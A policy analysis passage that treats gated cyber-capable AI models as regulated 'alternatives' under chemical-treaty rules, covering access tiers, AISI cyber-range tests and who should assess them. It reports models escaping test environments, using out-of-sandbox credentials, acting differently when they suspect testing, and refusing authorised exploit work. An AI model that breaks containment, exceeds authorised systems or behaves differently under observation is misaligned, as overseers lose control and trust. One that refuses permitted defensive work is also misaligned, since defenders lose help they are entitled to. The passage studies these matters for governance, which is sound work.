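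For some work, a narrower model cannot separate the useful capability from the dangerous one, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may want the same prediction about the same protein. Filtering training data may also work only for certain capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small share of documents but fails for general tendencies, such as producing abusive text. Skill at breaking into computer networks may also be hard to filter out because it draws on ordinary programming.

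The fourth premise assumes that an alternative must be equally useful. The EU's highest court rejected that standard in the lead chromate case. A vaccine team with a weaker model could make up for some of the loss by testing more candidates in the laboratory.

That answer is least convincing when the user is competing with an attacker. If someone has used an unfiltered model to design a virus, the people developing a treatment may need predictions at least as good as the attacker's. A small loss of accuracy could then lead to deaths, and an authority could reasonably set the acceptable loss close to zero. Developers will be tempted to describe many other uses in the same way, so the authority should ask for evidence that the task does involve competing with an attacker.

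The objection therefore holds for only a few uses, mainly defensive work on the most dangerous viruses. Even for these, the lack of an alternative need not be enough for an exemption. Article 60(4) of REACH also requires the applicant to show that the benefits outweigh the risk. If the benefits do outweigh it, the remaining way to reduce the danger is to let fewer people use the model.

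## Restricted access to the same AI model, tested on a cyber capability

By autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had models that could find flaws in software and write programs to exploit them, and neither company sold that ability to everyone. Ordinary customers got a version that refused the riskiest requests. Vetted customers could use the same model, or a specialised one, with fewer refusals. Governments that wanted to control the capability would have to decide whether this restricted access counts as an alternative or only as a condition of use, because its users would need an exemption only in the second case.

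### Who may use what

In April 2026 Anthropic invited a list of organisations to join a consortium called Project Glasswing, whose members used Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. The members included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) describes a similar invitation list on Amazon's cloud service, which gave priority to companies critical to the internet and to maintainers of open-source software. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations.

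Since June, Anthropic has released each model of this class in two forms. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards, but only approved organisations can use Mythos, which has fewer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls them "two configurations" of one model. When a customer asks Fable for something its safeguards cover, an older model answers instead. At the June launch, the older model was Opus 4.8, which could not reason well enough to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

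In August, OpenAI divided Daybreak, its programme for security work, into two tiers, Blue and Red. It released GPT-6 Astra in September. At launch, the public version reviewed code for security but did not create exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw (Android Central, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*). Only a small group of testers had access to Astra's full cyber capabilities. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but the company declined to name them.

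Both companies changed their arrangements in November. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, on the 5th, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on the 9th. The table shows access at the end of the month and is based mainly on OpenAI's help page for Daybreak, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

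| Access | Who is admitted | Check | What the developer withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | Any customer | No special check | Exploit writing, penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weak points) and most biology research |
| Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security teams and life scientists | Application to a verification programme | Less than in Fable, with monitoring for misuse |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | Paying customers | No special check | Exploit writing and other advanced cyber requests |
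| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Identity, intended use and risk | Usually the same as standard for Astra, but less for some earlier models |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | As for Blue, with a stricter standard of eligibility | GPT-6 Cyber, unless OpenAI approves it separately |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Some Red organisations | Separate approval and a verified security set-up | Work outside systems the customer owns or has permission to test |

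Anthropic's security customers now apply for access instead of waiting for an invitation. Companies on its enterprise plan can also use Mythos 5.2 without joining the verification programme, but only inside Claude Security, a product that scans code and tracks repairs. In August, OpenAI described both Daybreak tiers as open to approved individuals, but by the end of November individuals could apply only for the Blue tier.

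The name of an access tier is a poor guide to what the tier permits. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests for ordinary customers and 2.0% for those with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model available in the Red tier, completed 95.0%. Blue access removed the filters around Sol, but OpenAI had also trained Sol to refuse. The effective barrier for this kind of work was therefore between Blue and Red.

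### Alternative or condition of use?

A restricted tier keeps the dangerous capability available but limits who may use it, so it resembles the limits on workers' exposure that the European Commission attaches to a REACH authorisation. Those limits can greatly reduce harm, but a factory that installs ventilation to meet them is still using chromium trioxide rather than an alternative.

Restricted access can also fail to contain the capability. A vetted user may misuse it or lose control of an account. *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research*, a page on the news aggregator Feedbagel, includes a headline about unauthorised users reaching Mythos, although a headline alone is weak evidence. Competitors may also train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic says this happens on an industrial scale and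 can reproduce capabilities without the safeguards. It also claims to have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%.

Vetting customers does not prevent accidents at the developer. Over the summer, OpenAI's models escaped from internal test environments and broke into part of a major code repository, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. An honest customer could have a similar accident. In OpenAI's tests without special instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber stayed within the authorised systems 94.49% of the time and GPT-6 Cyber 99.93%, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). At those rates, 10,000 tests would produce about 551 violations with the older model and 7 with the newer one.

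Anthropic reports a similar improvement. It gave its models tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment), most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. But Mythos 5.2 voiced more suspicion that it was being tested than earlier Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

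The arrangement arguably counts as an alternative because Fable, the public version, can replace the full model for most people. A web designer who wants a faster checkout page can use Fable without being offered the full model's most dangerous abilities, and will probably never notice the restriction. The safeguards also interfere less than they did, with Anthropic recording about 60% fewer cyber blocks for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1 in early testing.

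This is a good argument for treating the public version as an alternative, but not the vetted tier, whose users still have the dangerous capability. If a treaty listed only the general release of such models, vetted access would count as an alternative to it, and a developer could comply by adding an application form. Listing the capability itself is safer, because vetted users would then need an exemption with conditions and an expiry date.

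Fable, the public version, is a weaker alternative than a model trained without hazardous data because it contains everything Mythos does. Anyone who gets past its safeguards has the full capability, so an assessor would have to test the safeguards as well as the model's ordinary answers.

### A listing for unaided intrusion

Suppose the parties to an AI treaty listed "unaided intrusion into defended networks", the ability to break into a network its owner is actively protecting without a person directing each step. OpenAI already uses a similar threshold, rating a model "Critical" if it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explains. By OpenAI's assessment, both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber meet OpenAI's threshold.

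The useful function is to find and repair flaws in systems one is responsible for before an attacker exploits them. It consists of three jobs: finding a possible flaw, proving that an attacker could exploit it, and repairing it. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that finding a flaw takes exactly the same reasoning as writing an exploit for it. If so, any model that is good at finding flaws can also prove that an attacker could exploit them.

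However, a model can do one job and refuse the other, as the public version of Astra does. Maintainers can often repair a flaw without an exploit. They have more need of an exploit when they must decide which of hundreds of reports are urgent, or when they want to confirm that a repair works. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked GPT-5.5 to write an exploit for a published flaw to check a repair in an authorised environment, and the standard version flagged the conversation as a possible cybersecurity risk.

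#### What the British tests measure

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on simulated networks that it calls cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", represents a corporate network with about 20 computers in four sections. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to plan and carry out the rest of the attack.

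AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on this range over ten runs each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. On 70 shorter tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web application, it matched the best models released four months before it. AISI therefore estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

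These results come from an independent tester, but they do not quite measure the listed capability. The ranges have no active defenders, lack some defensive tools and do not penalise a model for setting off alarms. A model that completed all 32 steps would therefore have shown that it can break into a vulnerable network, but not necessarily a defended one. The parties would need to add defenders to the test or remove the word "defended" from the listing. AISI also gives the range results less weight than the shorter tasks, because it has only a few ranges and cannot always tell whether a model stalled because of weak hacking skills or weak planning.

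### Comparing the possible replacements

**The public model**, which refuses some requests, suits routine work. OpenAI recommends its standard access for planning against threats, reviewing code and repairing flaws. The model is close to useless for proving that a flaw is dangerous. In one test of remote attacks, Astra refused every task even with Blue access, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95%. Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that many defenders had met high refusal rates from the leading models. It is unclear how well Fable finds flaws, because Anthropic's published scores for finding flaws are for Mythos.

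**The vetted tier** does all three jobs. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of the 1,829 published vulnerabilities in Anthropic's test. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated highly severe. OpenAI also used it to build working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, the operating system behind much of the internet, 588 of them previously unknown, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*.

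It is less clear whether all the flaws have been repaired. ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI sent Linux's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches and was still working on other fixes. The Vanguard USA, citing another news site, says that the owners had patched everything. A flaw remains dangerous until its repair reaches users, so a treaty body would need to know which account is correct.

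An earlier or smaller model might be good enough, depending on the job. Without its safeguards, Claude Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% of the vulnerabilities in Anthropic's test, about 150 (roughly 9%) fewer than Mythos 5.2. But GPT-5.6 Sol exploited only 166 Linux flaws, 82% fewer than the 948 GPT-6 Cyber exploited in the same system. The two comparisons involve different companies and tests, but they suggest that an older model falls less far behind at finding flaws, which defenders need most, than at exploiting them. Defenders would usually need vetted access to these models too, since the public versions have safeguards.

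Defenders can use open-weight models without anyone's approval and run them on their own computers. AISI estimates that a full run on its range cost $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.6. But attackers can download these models as easily as defenders can. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, refused a task, AISI's testers simply tried again.

The method that uses no AI model of this kind combines **automated tools with human experts**. One common tool, a fuzzer, feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and records which ones make it crash. Other tools search the code for known mistakes. Experts decide which findings matter and also test whole networks by attacking them with permission.

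Security teams have worked this way for decades, so it is clearly feasible. However, these methods had missed the 81 flaws in Firefox, a browser heavily tested for years. Experts are also expensive. Leon reports in *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber to Find Vulnerabilities Before Hackers Do* that the Linux exploits cost $1,279 each in computing, while one hacking contest regularly pays $20,000 to $70,000 per finding. This comparison overstates the model's cost advantage, because contest prizes reward difficult attacks on chosen targets and the computing cost leaves out the researchers' time.

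#### The three chemical tests applied

The table applies the essential-use conditions, the six Annex F headings and the REACH criteria to these options, combining them where they overlap. "Measured" means someone independent of the developers has tested the point or anyone can check it. "Claimed" means the evidence comes from a developer or its customers. "Unknown" means there is too little evidence of either kind.

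| Question | Refusing public model | Vetted tier | Earlier or smaller model | Tools and human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does society need it? (essential use) | Unknown | Claimed: protects critical infrastructure | Unknown | Unknown |
| Is it technically feasible? (all three) | Claimed: for finding and repair only | Claimed: for all three jobs | Claimed: for all three jobs, less well | Measured: in long use |
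| What does it cost, and can users afford it? (all three) | Measured: $8 per million input tokens for Fable 5.2 | Measured: same price for Mythos 5.2, before security costs | Measured: about half the cost of Opus 4.6 for GLM-5.2 | Unknown |
| How well does it find and repair flaws? (Annex F) | Unknown | Claimed: rediscovers 89.6% | Claimed: 81.3% for Opus 5.5 | Unknown |
| Is it safer? (all three) | Claimed: safeguards hold | Claimed: vetting prevents misuse | Measured: weaker at attack, but open copies have no effective controls | Unknown |
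| Is it available? (all three) | Measured: on sale | Measured: offered by application | Measured: on sale or free to download | Measured: on sale |
| Is it accessible? (Annex F) | Measured: few limits | Unknown: depends on approval | Measured: open to all with suitable computers | Unknown: depends on the supply of experts |
| Have users minimised use and leaks? (essential use) | Claimed | Claimed | Measured: impossible to enforce for open copies | Unknown |
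| Could models or staff already in service do the job? (essential use, in place of stocks) | Unknown | Unknown | Claimed: not for much exploit work | Unknown |
| Do benefits outweigh risks? (REACH) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The independent tests mostly concern attacks, so they help establish the danger but provide little evidence of how well each option repairs software. A treaty body would have to rely on developers for that evidence. In a better test, several teams would work on the same code, some using a vetted model, some an older model, and some fuzzers and experts. Assessors would count how many serious flaws each team correctly repaired in a month. The methyl bromide committee had field trials of this kind for strawberries.

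An exemption for reviewing and repairing ordinary code would be hard to justify. Public models offer that service, and under REACH's burden-of-proof rule, the lack of data on how well they work would count against the applicant.

Proving flaws and testing networks is a stronger case, because public models refuse the work. But an older cyber model may be enough. The older GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI rates one level below "Critical", has been available to all Red customers since November. It scored 32.1% on a test of exploit writing, while GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%. That difference alone would not rule out the older model, since an alternative can perform somewhat worse and still qualify. A water company checking its own network might manage with the older model and a few experts, but that might not be enough for a browser maker whose attackers have better tools.

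The likely result is an exemption for organisations that maintain widely used software or critical infrastructure, limited to systems they are authorised to test. Governments could simply register for such an exemption under the Stockholm Convention's procedure, but under the essential-use procedure they would have to explain why older models and expert teams could not do the job.

Accessibility would remain a problem. O'Shei argues that vetting favours large companies and leaves out the independent maintainers whose open-source software those companies depend on. Individual maintainers generally cannot get Daybreak Red, and some security researchers complain that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models. OpenAI has responded in part by searching open-source code for flaws at its own expense. It says its partners may also build the restricted models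 into security services for other companies. Maintainers benefit from these measures only if someone else chooses to help them.

Access has also depended on location. tbreak reported in September that Mythos 5.1 was limited to a set of American organisations. A hospital in another country could have had the same need and used the same software as one of those organisations, but it would not have had access to the model.

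### How long a finding would stay valid

A finding about chemical alternatives may hold for years, but AISI's estimate suggests a much shorter period for cyber capabilities. AISI describes Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, as among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen. If open-weight models followed with the usual delay, they would reach that level between August and November 2026.

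Open-weight models may take longer, and AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether they will repeat those jumps. AISI later tested Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on attack tasks, according to The Decoder. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

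Even seven months is shorter than a critical-use review or the time the REACH committees have to give an opinion. If a treaty body had begun assessing Mythos Preview in April 2026 and reported at the end of the year, Anthropic would have released three successors in the meantime. Between September and November, the share of published vulnerabilities that Mythos rediscovered rose from 78.3% to 89.6%.

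A provider can also withdraw an alternative. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its programming interface on 1 February 2027. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within days of their launch (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). It restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations after the US government lifted export controls. A defender who relied on either model as the approved alternative would have had to find another at once. Open-weight models avoid this problem because users keep their own copies.

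Some findings would stay true longer than others. The finding that a public model can review ordinary code should hold as long as developers keep selling such models, since new ones tend to be better. The finding that only the vetted tier can prove this kind of flaw would stop being true when an equally good model became widely available. The finding that restricting the tier keeps the capability from attackers would stop being true when an open-weight model caught up, and denying defenders access would then protect very little.

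A fixed five-year term, the usual length of a Stockholm exemption, would therefore be far too long. Six months would fit the evidence better, with an earlier review if an open-weight model passed a set point on a test range. Frequent reviews would burden hospitals and small companies, which need to plan their security. The treaty body could reduce this burden by retesting the models itself and asking users for new evidence only when the result had changed.

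### Who could judge the alternatives?

#### Developers

A developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI would be the applicant, the maker of the substitute and the main source of data. It has records of how often its models refuse requests and what vetted customers do with the models. It can also test a new model before outsiders have access. Developers sometimes publish unflattering results. OpenAI reported that, in a test of finding flaws and writing reports, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the general model it was built on.

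But developers also choose the tests. Anthropic's comparison lists Mythos 5.2 at 76.3% and GPT-6 Cyber at 61% on a cyber benchmark. According to a footnote, each company's scores come from different tasks, so a regulator could not use them to rank the two models. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue, so OpenAI has a reason to describe its own product as necessary.

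Unlike a company with only one chemical to sell, Anthropic loses little if a customer has to use the public version, because it charges the same for Fable and Mythos. It would lose more if officials decided that a rival's model or a team with a fuzzer was good enough. Because of this conflict of interest, developers should have to supply data, including failed tests, but should have no vote on whether an alternative is suitable.

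#### Government institutes

AISI and CAISI are better placed to test the models. AISI has tracked cyber capabilities since 2023, designs its own tasks and can compare models from several companies. AISI, Frontier Design and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release.

Such institutes still depend on developers for early access to closed models, and a developer that disliked a result could be less helpful next time. A treaty could remove that risk by legally requiring developers to provide access. The institutes would also need to test a model's ability to repair software as thoroughly as its ability to attack it.

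The interests of the testing institutes' governments are harder to deal with. The US government was among the first users of Astra's full cyber capabilities, and it has also restricted exports of Mythos. Officials in such a government might want to keep a tool for their own use while denying it to others. Few countries have institutes able to repeat the tests, so most parties would have to trust results from Britain or the United States. Bias would be easier to detect if at least two institutes from different countries tested each model and published their methods.

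#### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals and come from many countries, which makes it the closest existing counterpart to the Montreal Protocol's Panel. Governments outside the small group with advanced AI companies would probably trust its conclusions more than those of an American or British institute. The AI panel could also consider whether an alternative was accessible in poorer countries, which the developers' tests do not cover.

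The UN panel, however, summarises existing research in a yearly report and does not run tests or judge applications. If the gap between closed and open-weight models is only four to seven months, that report could be out of date before publication. Few of the panel's forty members, whose expertise spans the whole of AI, would be able to judge whether an exploit was necessary to repair a Linux flaw.

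A specialised committee would suit the task better. The UN panel could help choose its members and review its methods, while government institutes ran the tests. Its members would need to include working defenders, open-source maintainers and makers of rival tools, under conflict-of-interest rules like those the Montreal Protocol adopted for its own experts. The committee would need authority to issue a finding within weeks, even if governments took longer to act on it.
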